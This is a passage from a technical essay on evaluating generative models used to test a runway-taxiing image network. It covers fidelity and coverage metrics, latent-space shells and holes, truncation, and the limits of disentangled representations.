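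The choice of layer also matters. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that one late layer of VGG-16 worked considerably better than earlier layers, presumably because it puts less emphasis on exact spatial arrangement. That suits faces, but the runway network has to estimate position and heading, which depend on exactly where the centreline appears in the image. Two runway images with different correct answers may be close together in that layer's features. The engineer can check this by rendering pairs of simulator images that differ only by a metre of sideways offset. If the features of a pair are much closer together than the usual radius of a ball, a high coverage score is no evidence that the generator produces all the offsets.

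Outliers among the real images can distort density as well as precision. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, found a normalizing flow whose generated CIFAR-10 images had a density of 2.47, when a perfect generator would get 1. Of the 50,000 real images, 48,373 had no generated images in their balls, while four had more than 10,000 each in theirs. The four were unusual pictures, including a nearly all-grey ship and a horse that seemed to have two legs. When the researchers limited the size of the balls, the density fell to 0.00.

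Recall is even easier to inflate. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) shows this with a generator that returns only the two training images that lie farthest apart. Both are real, so precision is 1. With k = 1, the radius of each ball is the largest distance between any two training images, so the balls contain every training image and recall is 1 or close to it. In the example on the line, a generator that returned only 0 and 10 would score 1 on both metrics. Coverage would detect the problem, because neither generated point is near 2 or 3.

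Using fewer real images also puts the nearest neighbours farther away, so the balls are wider and hide small differences between real and generated images. A score of 0.9 from 2,000 images is therefore weaker evidence of a good match than 0.9 from 50,000.

Precision can be distorted when the embedding has many dimensions. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, put the real points on a sphere and the generated points on a smaller or larger sphere with the same centre. Precision should be near 0 unless the two spheres almost coincide. In high dimensions, it is near 1 for any smaller sphere and near 0 for a slightly larger one.

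This happens because two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius R are almost at right angles as seen from the centre, so by Pythagoras they are about √2·R apart. With any practical number of points, even the nearest neighbours are not much closer, so the ball around each real point has a radius of about √2·R. A generated point at distance s from the centre is about √(R² + s²) from each real point. It is therefore inside the balls if s is smaller than R, even if it lies at the centre, and outside them if s is larger than R.

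A further experiment on photographs used "generators" that only changed the contrast of training images. Washed-out images at 40% contrast had higher precision than images at full contrast. Coverage has the same bias because it uses the same balls around real images.

This matters for VAEs, which tend to produce blurry images. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed didn't test blur, but if it pulls embeddings inwards as low contrast does, the runway score of 0.897 is too high. The asymmetry reverses when the balls are drawn around the generated images, so they propose computing both versions and reporting the smaller.

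### Are all the scores flawed?

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that all current fidelity and diversity metrics are flawed. They collected the failures that earlier papers had reported separately, added new ones, and turned them into simple checks on artificial data where the right answer is known. For example, they dropped nine of ten clusters from the generated data, added an outlier, or changed the sample size. They ran six pairs of metrics through the checks, with a pass mark fixed in advance for each.

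No metric came close to passing every check. By a count of the entries in the paper's tables, density did best of the fidelity metrics, passing 18 of 30 checks, and coverage passed 13. Every metric failed when the data differed strongly in one dimension and not at all in many others, because the other dimensions mask the one difference in the Euclidean distance. This is the worrying case for someone testing a runway network, since a generator that omits only puddles is wrong in a few features and right in the rest. Every metric also failed the sample-size check, and many scores were still changing at around 10,000 points.

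They conclude that no metric can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. Comparing generators is less demanding, but the tester still has to show that the failures don't apply to the data at hand. By this standard, the CIT4DNN scores support the ranking of the three runway VAEs but not a claim that 0.897 is good enough.

Räisä and colleagues answer two possible objections. The first is that artificial data are unrealistic, to which they reply that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This argument is reasonable for outliers and sample size, which real data certainly involve, but weaker for checks such as a sphere inside a torus. The second is that a metric can be useful without being perfect. They agree, and ask only that users know which flaws affect them.

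Salvy and colleagues responded with two new metrics, Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage. Clipped Density changes density in two places. It shrinks any ball that is larger than the median ball down to the median radius, and it lets no generated image count for more than 1. If c_j is the number of these balls that contain the generated image y_j, the score is the average over all generated images of:

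$$\min(c_j/k,\ 1)$$

In the example on the line, the ball around 10 shrinks from radius 7 to radius 1, so the point at 6 falls outside and the score is 0.8 instead of 1.8. The method then divides by the score that the real points get against one another. This is also 0.8, because no other real point is near 10, so the final score is 1.0. The outlier no longer raises the score directly, but because of the division, a generated set can still score 1.0 with as many bad points as there are real outliers, which matters with five points and much less with thousands.

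Clipped Coverage checks for k generated images near each real image, rather than one, and is scaled so that it falls in proportion to the share of bad images. Both scores are meant to be interpretable on their own, so a score of 0.4 means "as good as a set with 40% good images". A GAN trained on chest X-rays scored 0.06 and 0.03, low enough to reject it without comparing it with another generator.

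Later work by the same team weakens that claim. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) traces many of the remaining failures to hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of a great many others in high-dimensional data. The paper's correction rescales the distances until all real points have about the same average distance to their neighbours, and discards generated points that don't fit the local scale. One generated bedroom picture fell in the neighbourhoods of 64 real pictures before the correction and 4 after it.

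The correction was tested on a diffusion model with a guidance setting that makes images more typical and less varied, so coverage should fall when guidance is switched on. The 2025 version of Clipped Coverage rose from 0.64 to 0.83, but with corrected distances it fell from 0.79 to 0.55. Because the correction lowered the score with guidance from 0.83 to 0.55, the uncorrected score was not safe to read as a percentage of good images.

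The correction raised Clipped Density from 18 to 23 passes on the 30 checks, and Clipped Coverage from 18 to 22. Agreement with people who tried to tell real images from generated ones held steady or improved. These are the best published results here, but seven or eight failures remain, and the correction works only with metrics that already resist outliers. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) shows that the common pairs of scores are only the end points of a curve of trade-offs between precision and recall. Two generators can therefore share the end points but differ in between, for instance in how often they generate each kind of weather.

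### What to put in a fidelity report

A useful report breaks the scores down by operating condition, because any overall score can hide a large gap. For the runway, the conditions could be clear sky or cloud, combined with the aircraft being left of, right of or near the centre. If one condition made up 7% of the runway test images, or about a thousand, the generator could miss it entirely, score 0.969 on everything else and still reach about 0.90 overall.

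FID is a poor choice for this breakdown. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that a GAN had a good FID on ImageNet classes such as lemons and broccoli, although its recall there was very low. Images in those classes vary little, so missing most of the variety barely worsens FID. Runways in thick cloud also vary little, so their FID could look good for the same reason. Coverage paired with either precision or density would be better, in the clipped and corrected versions if possible. The report should also list the real images that no generated image covers, so that an engineer can see what they have in common.

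Each score should be reported with an uncertainty interval. Salvy and colleagues (2025) found that the spread of their scores shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so a condition with 100 images has ten times the uncertainty of one with 10,000. A coverage of 0.9 measured on 100 images is uncertain by roughly 0.06 either way. Resampling the images with replacement, the usual way to get an interval, doesn't work well here because two copies of the same image are at distance zero and shrink the balls. Drawing repeated random subsets without duplicates avoids this. Dola and colleagues did something similar when they compared CIT4DNN's tests with random VAE samples, drawing 500 images from each set 100 times. All conditions should use the same subset size, since the scores depend on it.

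Resampling doesn't capture random variation from training. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw FID vary by up to 14% between consecutive training iterations of StyleGAN, so the report should cover more than one trained copy of the generator.

Finally, the real images should be ones that neither the VAE nor f was trained on. A VAE that had memorised its training images would score perfectly against them. If the images came from f's training set, the comparison would show only that the generator can produce situations f was trained on. The engineer should hold out whole taxi runs rather than individual frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a held-out frame would often have a near-copy in the training set. The engineer should also score half of the held-out runs against the other half, to see how real data score on the same metrics.

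## Sampling where the generator was trained: shells, holes and truncation

A fidelity score describes images decoded from random draws from the prior. A tester who works through regions chooses latent points deliberately, and can easily choose points unlike any the decoder was trained on. The decoder still returns an image for such a point, and if f fails on that image, the generator may be at fault. A point can be unsuitable because it is unusually close to or far from the origin, or because the encoder placed no training images near it.

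### How far from the origin the mass lies

The density of a standard normal distribution at a point z depends only on the point's distance r from the origin:

$$p(z) = (2\pi)^{-k/2}\, e^{-r^2/2}$$

The density is highest at the origin, but there is very little space there. The points at distance r form a sphere whose surface grows in proportion to r^(k−1). Multiplying surface by density gives the distribution of the distance, which statisticians call the chi distribution with k degrees of freedom:

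$$f(r) = \frac{r^{k-1} e^{-r^2/2}}{2^{k/2-1}\,\Gamma(k/2)}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\Gamma((k+1)/2)}{\Gamma(k/2)}$$

The squared distance r² is the sum of k squared coordinates, each with mean 1, so its mean is k. The variance of r is therefore k minus the square of the mean of r.

| Axes | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Range holding 99% of draws | Draws within distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
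| 2 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.10 to 3.26 | 39% |
| 8 | 2.74 | 0.70 | 1.16 to 4.69 | 0.2% |
| 512 | 22.6 | 0.71 | 20.8 to 24.5 | practically none |

In the runway generator's eight dimensions, a thin layer at distance 2.74 from the origin has about 1,160 times the volume of an equally thin layer at distance 1, while the density there is only 26 times lower. Almost all draws therefore land in a shell around the origin. Relative to its radius, this shell is fairly thick in eight dimensions but very thin in 512.

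### Turning the shell into sampling rules

To use the shell, a tester picks a target share d of the mass and leaves half of the remainder at each end. If F is the cumulative distribution of r, the inner and outer radii are:

$$r_{in} = F^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1-d}{2}\right), \qquad r_{out} = F^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1+d}{2}\right)$$

With two axes, F(r) is 1 − e^(−r²/2), so for d = 99% the outer radius is √(−2 ln 0.005) = 3.255, the value in the worked example of the CIT4DNN paper by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024). Dola and colleagues' earlier work on Input Distribution Coverage gives radii of 0.25 and 5.22 for five axes and a share of 99.99%. Both papers define the shell as the narrowest one that holds the target share, but these radii are the equal-tail values. The narrowest 99% shell in two dimensions would end at about 3.05. For the eight runway axes, the two definitions give radii that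 differ by less than 0.1, so either will do if the tester states which.

Cells near the origin do not intersect the shell. With 20 equally likely intervals per axis, the two intervals next to zero end at ±0.126. A cell that uses one of these two on all eight axes lies entirely within 0.36 of the origin, far inside the shell's inner radius of 1.16. Every cell built only from the six central intervals of each axis also lies inside that radius. Testers using either method leave out these cells, which number about 1.7 million out of 25.6 billion.

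Blending two latent vectors causes a similar problem. The midpoint of two independent draws has half the variance on each axis, so its typical distance is 2.74/√2 = 1.94 with eight axes. About 5% of midpoints fall inside the inner radius of the 99% shell, compared with 0.5% of ordinary draws. With 512 axes the typical midpoint is at 16.0, more than nine standard deviations below the mean, so straight interpolation leaves the shell practically every time. Rescaling fixes this. If the tester blends z₁ and z₂ with weights 1−t and t, the following vector has exactly the prior's distribution again:

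$$z_t = \frac{(1-t)\,z_1 + t\,z_2}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2 + t^2}}$$

When measuring an existing suite, Dola and colleagues represent each image by the mean of its encoder distribution. These means lie closer to the origin, on average, than draws from the prior. If the encoded data match the prior, the variance of the means and the average variance of the encoder distributions add up to 1 on each axis. An encoder with a standard deviation of 0.5 on all eight axes therefore gives means with an average squared distance from the origin of 6 instead of 8, and some ordinary images may fall inside the shell's inner radius. Drawing one point from each image's encoder distribution avoids this bias but adds some noise.

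### Does an unusual distance mean a rare input?

CIT4DNN also uses the radii to look for rare inputs. Its most extreme setting uses the band between the central 99.99% and the central 99.9999% of the mass. For the runway generator, this band consists of two shells, at radii of about 0.35 to 0.62 and 5.79 to 6.66. About one random draw in 20,000 lands in each shell, so random sampling fills the band slowly. In an hour it produced 1.7 billion runway points, of which 169,000 were in the band.

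Dola and colleagues compared how often two networks trained for the same task disagreed on tests from the central 99% and on tests from this band. The disagreement rates are their failure counts divided by their test counts.

| Dataset | Failures in the central 99% | Failures in the rare band |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers | 18.6% | 24.6% |
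| Runway | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Driving simulator | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Failures are more frequent in the band on four of the five datasets, although the increase is large only for digits. It's less clear that the band contains rare images. Samples rarely fall as close to the origin as 0.5, but the prior density there is 38 times the density at the typical distance of 2.74, and about 60 million times the density at distance 6. Few people are close to average in height, weight, arm length and five other measurements at once, but such a person isn't extreme. Likewise, a decoder may turn the innermost points into average-looking runways.

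The evidence on this is indirect and mixed. Pulling StyleGAN's latent vectors towards their average makes images more realistic and less varied, which suggests that images from the centre are bland. However, StyleGAN's W space is not a VAE's latent space. Dola and colleagues found that digits from the band varied more in brightness, stroke movements and orientation than digits from the central 99%, which supports calling the band rare. But they don't report failures or variety for the inner and outer shells separately, and they measured realism only in the central 99%.

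The published algorithm builds a separate set of tests for each shell, so a band that leaves out the middle of the mass should need nearly twice as many tests as one that includes it. For the runway, though, the central 99% took 13,504 tests and the band from 49% to 99% took 13,534, so it is unclear how many of the rare tests came from the inner shell.

An engineer can check whether a generator's inner shells contain rare cases by decoding a few hundred points from each shell and comparing them with the real images. If the images from the inner shells look like the most ordinary runways, they should not count as rare tests. Images from the outer shells may still occur at a different rate than the prior implies. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, cite a result that a normal prior produces light-tailed data if the decoder is Lipschitz,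 meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. If large sideways offsets are more common in service than a light-tailed distribution allows, the generator will produce them too rarely.

### Why holes form

Keeping to the shell does not protect against prior holes, because a hole can lie at a perfectly typical distance. To find them, the tester needs the aggregate posterior, which is the average of the encoder's clouds over the N training images:

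$$q(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(z|x_i)$$

A hole is a place where p(z) is high and q(z) is low. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* says that training almost never reaches these places, so the decoder has not learned what to generate there. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) lists obscure and corrupted images among the results. Suppose the simulator recorded only four levels of cloud. The encoded runway images could form four clusters along a weather axis, and the points between them might decode to a plausible half-cloudy sky or to a blurred image.

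VAE training does penalise the gap between q(z) and the prior, but only as one part of the penalty:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x_i)\,\|\,p(z)) = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The mutual information I(x;z) measures how well a latent vector identifies its image. The decoder needs that information to rebuild the image, so the penalty never falls to zero, and training balances the gap against reconstruction error.

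Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, explain why training tends to favour reconstruction over matching the encoded data to the prior. Near the best solution, the training loss behaves like (d − r) log γ, where d is the number of pixel values, r is the number of dimensions in which the images vary, and γ is the variance that the decoder assumes for its pixel errors. For the runway images d is 512, so if r is about 8, d − r is about 504. As reconstruction improves, γ shrinks towards zero and the loss falls without limit, whether or not the encoded data are distributed like the prior. A VAE can therefore learn which images are possible while getting their probabilities wrong.

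Some latent spaces have no holes. In the 2022 paper, plain VAEs for text had none, and holes appeared only when researchers applied methods to prevent posterior collapse, in which the encoder stops passing on information about its input.

### How to find holes

The tester should encode images, draw a point from each image's cloud and compare these points with draws from the prior. Checking each axis alone is not enough, because it can miss holes. If the first coordinate follows a bell curve and the second equals the first or its negative, chosen at random, both coordinates follow the same bell curve and have zero correlation. But all the points lie on two crossing lines, and the rest of the plane is a hole.

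For an overall measure, Dola and colleagues suggest maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With encoded points z and z′, prior draws v and v′, and a similarity function κ that falls with distance, it is:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(z,v)]$$

With a suitable κ, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Its value depends on κ, so values from different papers are not comparable. A tester can get a baseline by computing the MMD between two sets of prior draws.

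MMD doesn't locate holes, but the tester can find those visible in pairs of axes by counting encoded points. Dividing each of two axes into 20 intervals that are equally likely under the prior gives 400 boxes. If the runway's 80,000 encoded training images matched the prior, each box would hold about 200 of them, so a box with five is almost certainly part of a hole. For holes that involve more axes, the tester can train a classifier to distinguish encoded points from an equal number of prior draws. If D(z) is the classifier's probability that z is an encoded point, then D(z)/(1 − D(z)) estimates q(z)/p(z). A ratio of 0.05 means the data are 20 times sparser at z than the prior implies.

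Decoding latent points can also reveal holes. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), a study of models that imitate recorded behaviour, compares how often encoded points and prior draws decode to valid trajectories. The model whose encoded points were valid most often also had the largest gap between the two rates. Good reconstructions therefore don't show that a latent space is free of holes.

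Dutta and Moran propose a formal check that splits the data into three parts, one to train the model, one to estimate q(z), and one to hold out. They then generate many artificial datasets from the estimated q(z) and compute the share in which a chosen statistic is at least as large as in the held-out data. A share very close to 0 or 1 is a warning that the generated and held-out data differ. The same comparison can be made with the prior in place of q(z).

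In their introductory example, the true latent points formed two clusters and the model assumed a normal prior. Samples from the prior failed the check, while samples from the estimated q(z) passed. But the check used the overall mean of the data, and the clusters were not centred on zero. A simple offset would have produced the same result, so the example provides little evidence about gaps between clusters. To find holes, a tester needs a statistic that is sensitive to them.

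### Closing the holes

Dai and Wipf close the gap with a second VAE:

1. Train an ordinary VAE on the images and encode them, which gives a set of latent vectors z.
2. Train a small second VAE on those vectors, with its own latent vector u and a standard normal prior.
3. To generate an image, draw u from the prior, decode it to z, and decode z to an image.

For the second VAE, the data fill all the available dimensions, so d − r is zero and the term that dominated training disappears. The two VAEs have to be trained separately. When the researchers trained them together, the extra parameters slightly improved the reconstructions but not the samples.

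| Dataset | MMD to the prior, one stage | MMD, two stages | FID, one stage | FID, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.85 | 0.43 | 54.5 | 12.6 |
| Clothing | 1.37 | 0.40 | 60.0 | 29.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.08 | 0.00 | 76.7 | 72.9 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 7.42 | 0.29 | 60.5 | 44.4 |

The one-stage FID scores are for a VAE that also learns γ. On CIFAR-10 the mismatch disappeared but the images barely improved, so holes were probably not that generator's main problem. The benefit also depends on the first stage. In the CIT4DNN study, the second stage improved the runway generator's coverage but not the digit generator's, which fell from 0.756 to 0.751.

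A tester with a two-stage VAE should divide the space of u, because the encoded data match the prior there. To place an existing photograph in that space, the tester runs both encoders in turn. Some holes can remain because the second decoder is continuous. If the vectors z form separate clusters, some values of u must map to the space between them.

Other researchers replace the normal prior with a learned one. *A Contrastive Learning Approach for Training Variational Autoencoder Priors* (2020) multiplies the prior by a ratio like the classifier's above, which lowers its density in the holes. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) uses a learned rule that accepts or rejects draws. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) reports an MMD of 0.3532 for a plain VAE, 0.2978 for the 2020 method and 0.2448 for the best version of its own method. The lowest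 value is 31% below the plain VAE's, so much of the mismatch remains.

The 2025 paper also varied the weight on the KL term. A very high weight almost removed the holes and made the learned priors unnecessary. But raising the weight also makes the reconstructed images blurrier, which is a problem for an engineer who needs to see the runway centreline.

The simplest method is to skip the prior and sample from q(z), by picking a random training image and drawing a point from its cloud. In VAE experiments, Dutta and Moran report that sampling from an estimate of q(z) improved results on clustered and heavy-tailed data, and did about as well as more flexible priors. But the samples stay close to the training images, a drawback for a tester who wants new combinations. Sampling from q(z) also removes the simple formula for the probability of a box, as a learned prior does. The two-stage VAE keeps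 that formula in the space of u, which makes it the best fit for latent test classes.

### Truncation

GAN users often avoid poorly trained parts of the latent space by truncation. In StyleGAN, with w̄ for the average vector, the formula is:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

With ψ = 1 nothing changes, and with ψ = 0 every image of a class starts from the same average vector. For values in between, each vector keeps its direction from the average but only a fraction ψ of its distance.

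Merabishvili and colleagues tested six values of ψ on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. For each setting, two assessors looked at 25 images that had flipped the classifier's answer and judged whether each was still a valid example of its original class. The cells give the number of valid images, their diversity (the average perceptual distance between pairs), and what the paper calls the fault rate.

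| Setting | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ = 1.0 | 11, 0.194, 2.2% | 23, 0.240, 5.3% | 13, 0.424, 4.7% |
| ψ = 0.9 | 12, 0.224, 2.3% | 24, 0.236, 4.8% | 13, 0.404, 5.2% |
| ψ = 0.8 | 16, 0.215, 3.5% | 25, 0.173, 3.5% | 16, 0.400, 6.3% |
| ψ = 0.7 | 14, 0.190, 2.6% | 25, 0.203, 3.5% | 15, 0.406, 6.0% |
| ψ = 0.6 | 20, 0.152, 4.4% | 24, 0.166, 6.1% | 17, 0.383, 10.7% |
| ψ = 0.5 | 17, 0.143, 3.8% | 25, 0.170, 4.8% | 16, 0.338, 13.5% |
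| ψ adapted to each vector | 15, 0.252, 9.3% | 22, 0.214, 13.0% | 13, 0.421, 5.1% |
| Truncation alone | 19, 0.156, 3.8% | 25, 0.227, 26.8% | 16, 0.386, 6.0% |

The methods in all rows except the last also blend in features of a rival class. The method in the last row lowers ψ step by step until the classifier changes its answer. Most of the images found this way were valid, so moving towards the average does not always make an image easier for a classifier.

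With 25 images per setting, a validity rate of 52% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The rise from 11 to 20 valid digits is probably real, though it is the largest change among many comparisons. The rise from 13 to 17 on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance, and the clothing images were nearly all valid to begin with. Diversity fell by 20 to 29% between ψ = 1.0 and ψ = 0.5 on all three datasets, as expected from truncation.

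The fault rate is the number of valid images divided by the number of starting vectors the search used, so it measures how productive the search was, not how often the classifier fails. The paper is also inconsistent about which search is better. Blending is better according to the abstract, and truncation alone is better according to the results section. In the table, truncation alone does better on clothing and blending does better on the other two datasets.

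Truncation can also make the measured failure rate too low, because it removes the unusual inputs on which networks tend to fail. Applying the same formula with ψ = 0.6 to the runway VAE, whose average latent vector is the origin, puts 99% of truncated vectors within 2.69 of the origin. About half of ordinary draws lie farther out. Suppose f fails on 1% of images within distance 3.5 and on 10% of those beyond it. About 14% of ordinary draws lie beyond 3.5, so the true failure rate under the prior is 2.3%. Almost no truncated vectors reach that far, so the tester would measure 1.0%.

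Weighting each test by how much truncation changed its probability can correct a mild case. The weight for a truncated point at distance r from the origin is:

$$\frac{p(z)}{p_\psi(z)} = \psi^{k}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\psi^2} - 1\right)\right)$$

The weights grow so fast with distance from the origin that their variance is infinite once ψ is 1/√2 (about 0.71) or lower, and a few distant points then dominate the estimate. In StyleGAN's W space, the tester can't compute the weights because the space has no density formula. To estimate a failure rate, the tester should sample with ψ = 1 and have people discard the invalid images. Truncation should be used only for finding failures.

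## Giving the regions a meaning: disentanglement and text conditions

Sampling where the decoder was trained gives plausible runways, but each region is only a set of number ranges. Suppose f fails in the cell where the third latent coordinate lies between 0.67 and 1.28. A safety engineer can't look up how often an airport has the conditions in that cell, or collect more photographs of them. With a description such as "low sun, worn centre line", the engineer could do both, and could also forbid taxiing in those conditions until the network is fixed. One way to get descriptions is to train the generator so that each latent axis controls one nameable property. Another is to write the descriptions first and have a text-to-image model generate matching pictures.

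### Training for one property per axis

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, call a representation disentangled if a change in one dimension corresponds to a change in one factor of variation and hardly depends on the other factors. A disentangled runway generator would have a dimension that changed sideways offset without changing heading or cloud. They acknowledge that the definition is simplistic because it doesn't allow for correlated factors, such as low sun and long shadows.

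The main methods change the KL penalty in VAE training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split its average over the training images into three parts:

$$I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j))$$

The mutual information on the left also appeared in the split that explained prior holes. The other two terms add up to the gap between q(z) and the prior. The middle term, called the total correlation, is zero only if the axes are independent of one another across the whole dataset. The sum on the right measures how far the distribution along each axis is from its bell curve.

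- β-VAE multiplies all three parts by a number β greater than 1. This pushes the axes towards independence at the cost of blurrier reconstructions.
- FactorVAE, Kim and Mnih's method, keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation.
- β-TCVAE, from Chen and colleagues, multiplies only the total correlation by β, which is the same objective with γ = β − 1.

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which depends on every training image. FactorVAE trains a discriminator to tell encoded points from points whose coordinates it has shuffled between images. β-TCVAE applies a weighted formula to each training batch, which gives a slightly biased estimate but needs no extra network.

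A low total correlation doesn't guarantee meaningful axes, because an encoder that ignored its input and returned the prior for every image would also have a total correlation of zero. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) addresses poor reconstructions differently, by limiting the latent information at first and relaxing the limit during training. The encoder should then learn one factor at a time, beginning with the one that most reduces the reconstruction error. That order is bad for a runway tester, because cloud changes far more pixels than worn paint does.

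### Scoring the axes

To score a generator's disentanglement, researchers use data whose true factors they know. The original β-VAE score fixes one factor, varies the others, and trains a linear classifier to identify the fixed factor from the latent differences. Kim and Mnih found a model that scored 100% even though it did not capture the orientation of the shapes, because the classifier can identify a single missing factor by elimination. Their replacement score finds the latent axis that varies least when a factor is fixed and predicts the factor from that axis alone.

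Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For K known factors v_k with entropy H(v_k), where j(k) is the axis that reveals most about v_k, it is:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j(k)};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j(k)} I(z_j;v_k)\Big)$$

A generator's mutual information gap (MIG) is close to 1 if each factor has an axis to itself, and close to 0 if the best two axes for each factor are equally informative. The tester can compute the MIG for offset and heading, but can compute it for worn paint only if someone labels the wear.

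### Why the images can't reveal the axes

A standard normal distribution in several dimensions is unchanged by any rotation. So if G is a generator and R is a rotation, the generator G′(z) = G(Rᵀz) produces the same images as G with the same probabilities. But G′ produces at Rz the image that G produces at z, so the cells contain different images for the two generators.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect on coverage. Dividing each axis into four equally likely intervals, with boundaries at −0.674, 0 and 0.674, gives eight axis-interval pairs. A value of exactly 0 belongs to the interval that starts at 0. The suite consists of the four images at (±1, ±1).

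| Rotation | Positions of the four images | Intervals hit on each axis | Pairs hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (±1, ±1) | 2 | 4 of 8 |
| 30° | (0.37, 1.37), (−1.37, 0.37), (−0.37, −1.37), (1.37, −0.37) | 4 | 8 of 8 |
| 45° | (0, ±1.41), (±1.41, 0) | 3 | 6 of 8 |

The same four images score 50%, 100% or 75%, depending on an orientation that makes no difference to what the generator draws.

The rotation changes the MIG. If offset lies along the first axis, then after a turn of 45 degrees both axes carry equal information about it, and the gap for offset falls to zero. But when the encoded data match the prior exactly, the total correlation is zero in every orientation, so the FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalties are the same for all of them.

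However, a VAE's training does make some orientations of the latent axes more likely than others. The encoder describes each image's cloud by one spread per axis, so it can't accurately describe a long cloud that lies at an angle to the axes. But nothing ties the resulting axes to properties that an engineer would name.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem goes beyond rotations of a normal distribution. Their theorem assumes a latent vector with at least two coordinates and a density that factorises, p(z) = ∏p(z_i). There are then infinitely many invertible maps f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and every coordinate of f(z) changes when any single coordinate of z changes:

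$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ almost everywhere, for all } i, j$$

One such map turns each coordinate into a normal variable by matching percentiles, applies a rotation that mixes all the coordinates, and then undoes the percentile matching. It also works for a uniform distribution on a square, which a rotation alone would generally change.

Suppose a training method finds axes that are perfectly disentangled with respect to z. A second model with latent vector f(z) produces the same distribution of images, but those axes are completely entangled with respect to f(z). The method uses only images, so it can't distinguish the two models. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same group, points out that more images don't help.

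The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, so it leaves open whether real images have structure that favours the right axes. Locatello and colleagues therefore also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, with six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds (the numbers that set a network's starting weights). Method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seeds accounted for the rest. Models with a good seed and a badly chosen penalty often scored higher than models with a bad seed and a well-chosen penalty.

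They also tested whether good settings carry over by choosing the settings that scored best on one seed, training with a new seed, and comparing the result with a randomly chosen model. On the same dataset and score, the chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score changed as well.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to over 14,000 models, added photographs of a real robot arm, and came to the same conclusions. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty made the coordinates of points drawn from the encoder's clouds less correlated, but the coordinates of the clouds' means more correlated. Input Distribution Coverage uses the means to place existing images. If their coordinates are correlated,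 real images will rarely reach some interval combinations that are common under the prior, and the coverage score will be lower for a reason unrelated to the tester's choice of images.

### What labels and pairs restore

Later theoretical work studies what extra information makes the latent variables identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to harmless changes such as reordering the axes. Stretching an axis is also harmless for test classes, because the boundaries between equally likely intervals move with the stretch and each class keeps the same images.

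Paired images are one such source of information. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026), a paper on learning physical dynamics, summarises a result that pairs of observations that share some factors identify the latent variables up to a separate rescaling of each axis. A simulator can easily supply such pairs by rendering the same aircraft position under two skies. Labels can also provide this information. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) traces this approach to work from 2019 and 2020, which assumes that an observed variable, such as a weather label, changes the distribution of every latent component strongly enough, and that the components are independent once the label is known.

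*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves identifiability without labels under two conditions on the data. Each factor must change the image in a direction at right angles to the effects of the others (an orthogonal Jacobian), and every combination of factor values must be possible. Taxi recordings could easily break the second condition. An aircraft far to the left usually points back towards the centreline, so the recordings may contain no large offsets with an outward heading. An engineer who controls the simulator can add those combinations before training.

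Testers may only need to identify groups of latent variables, not each variable. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) studies what remains identifiable under minimal assumptions, and its results concern such groups. For example, the variables that influence two parts of the observation can be separated from those that influence only one. A tester might then be able to name a group of axes "sky" without naming each axis.

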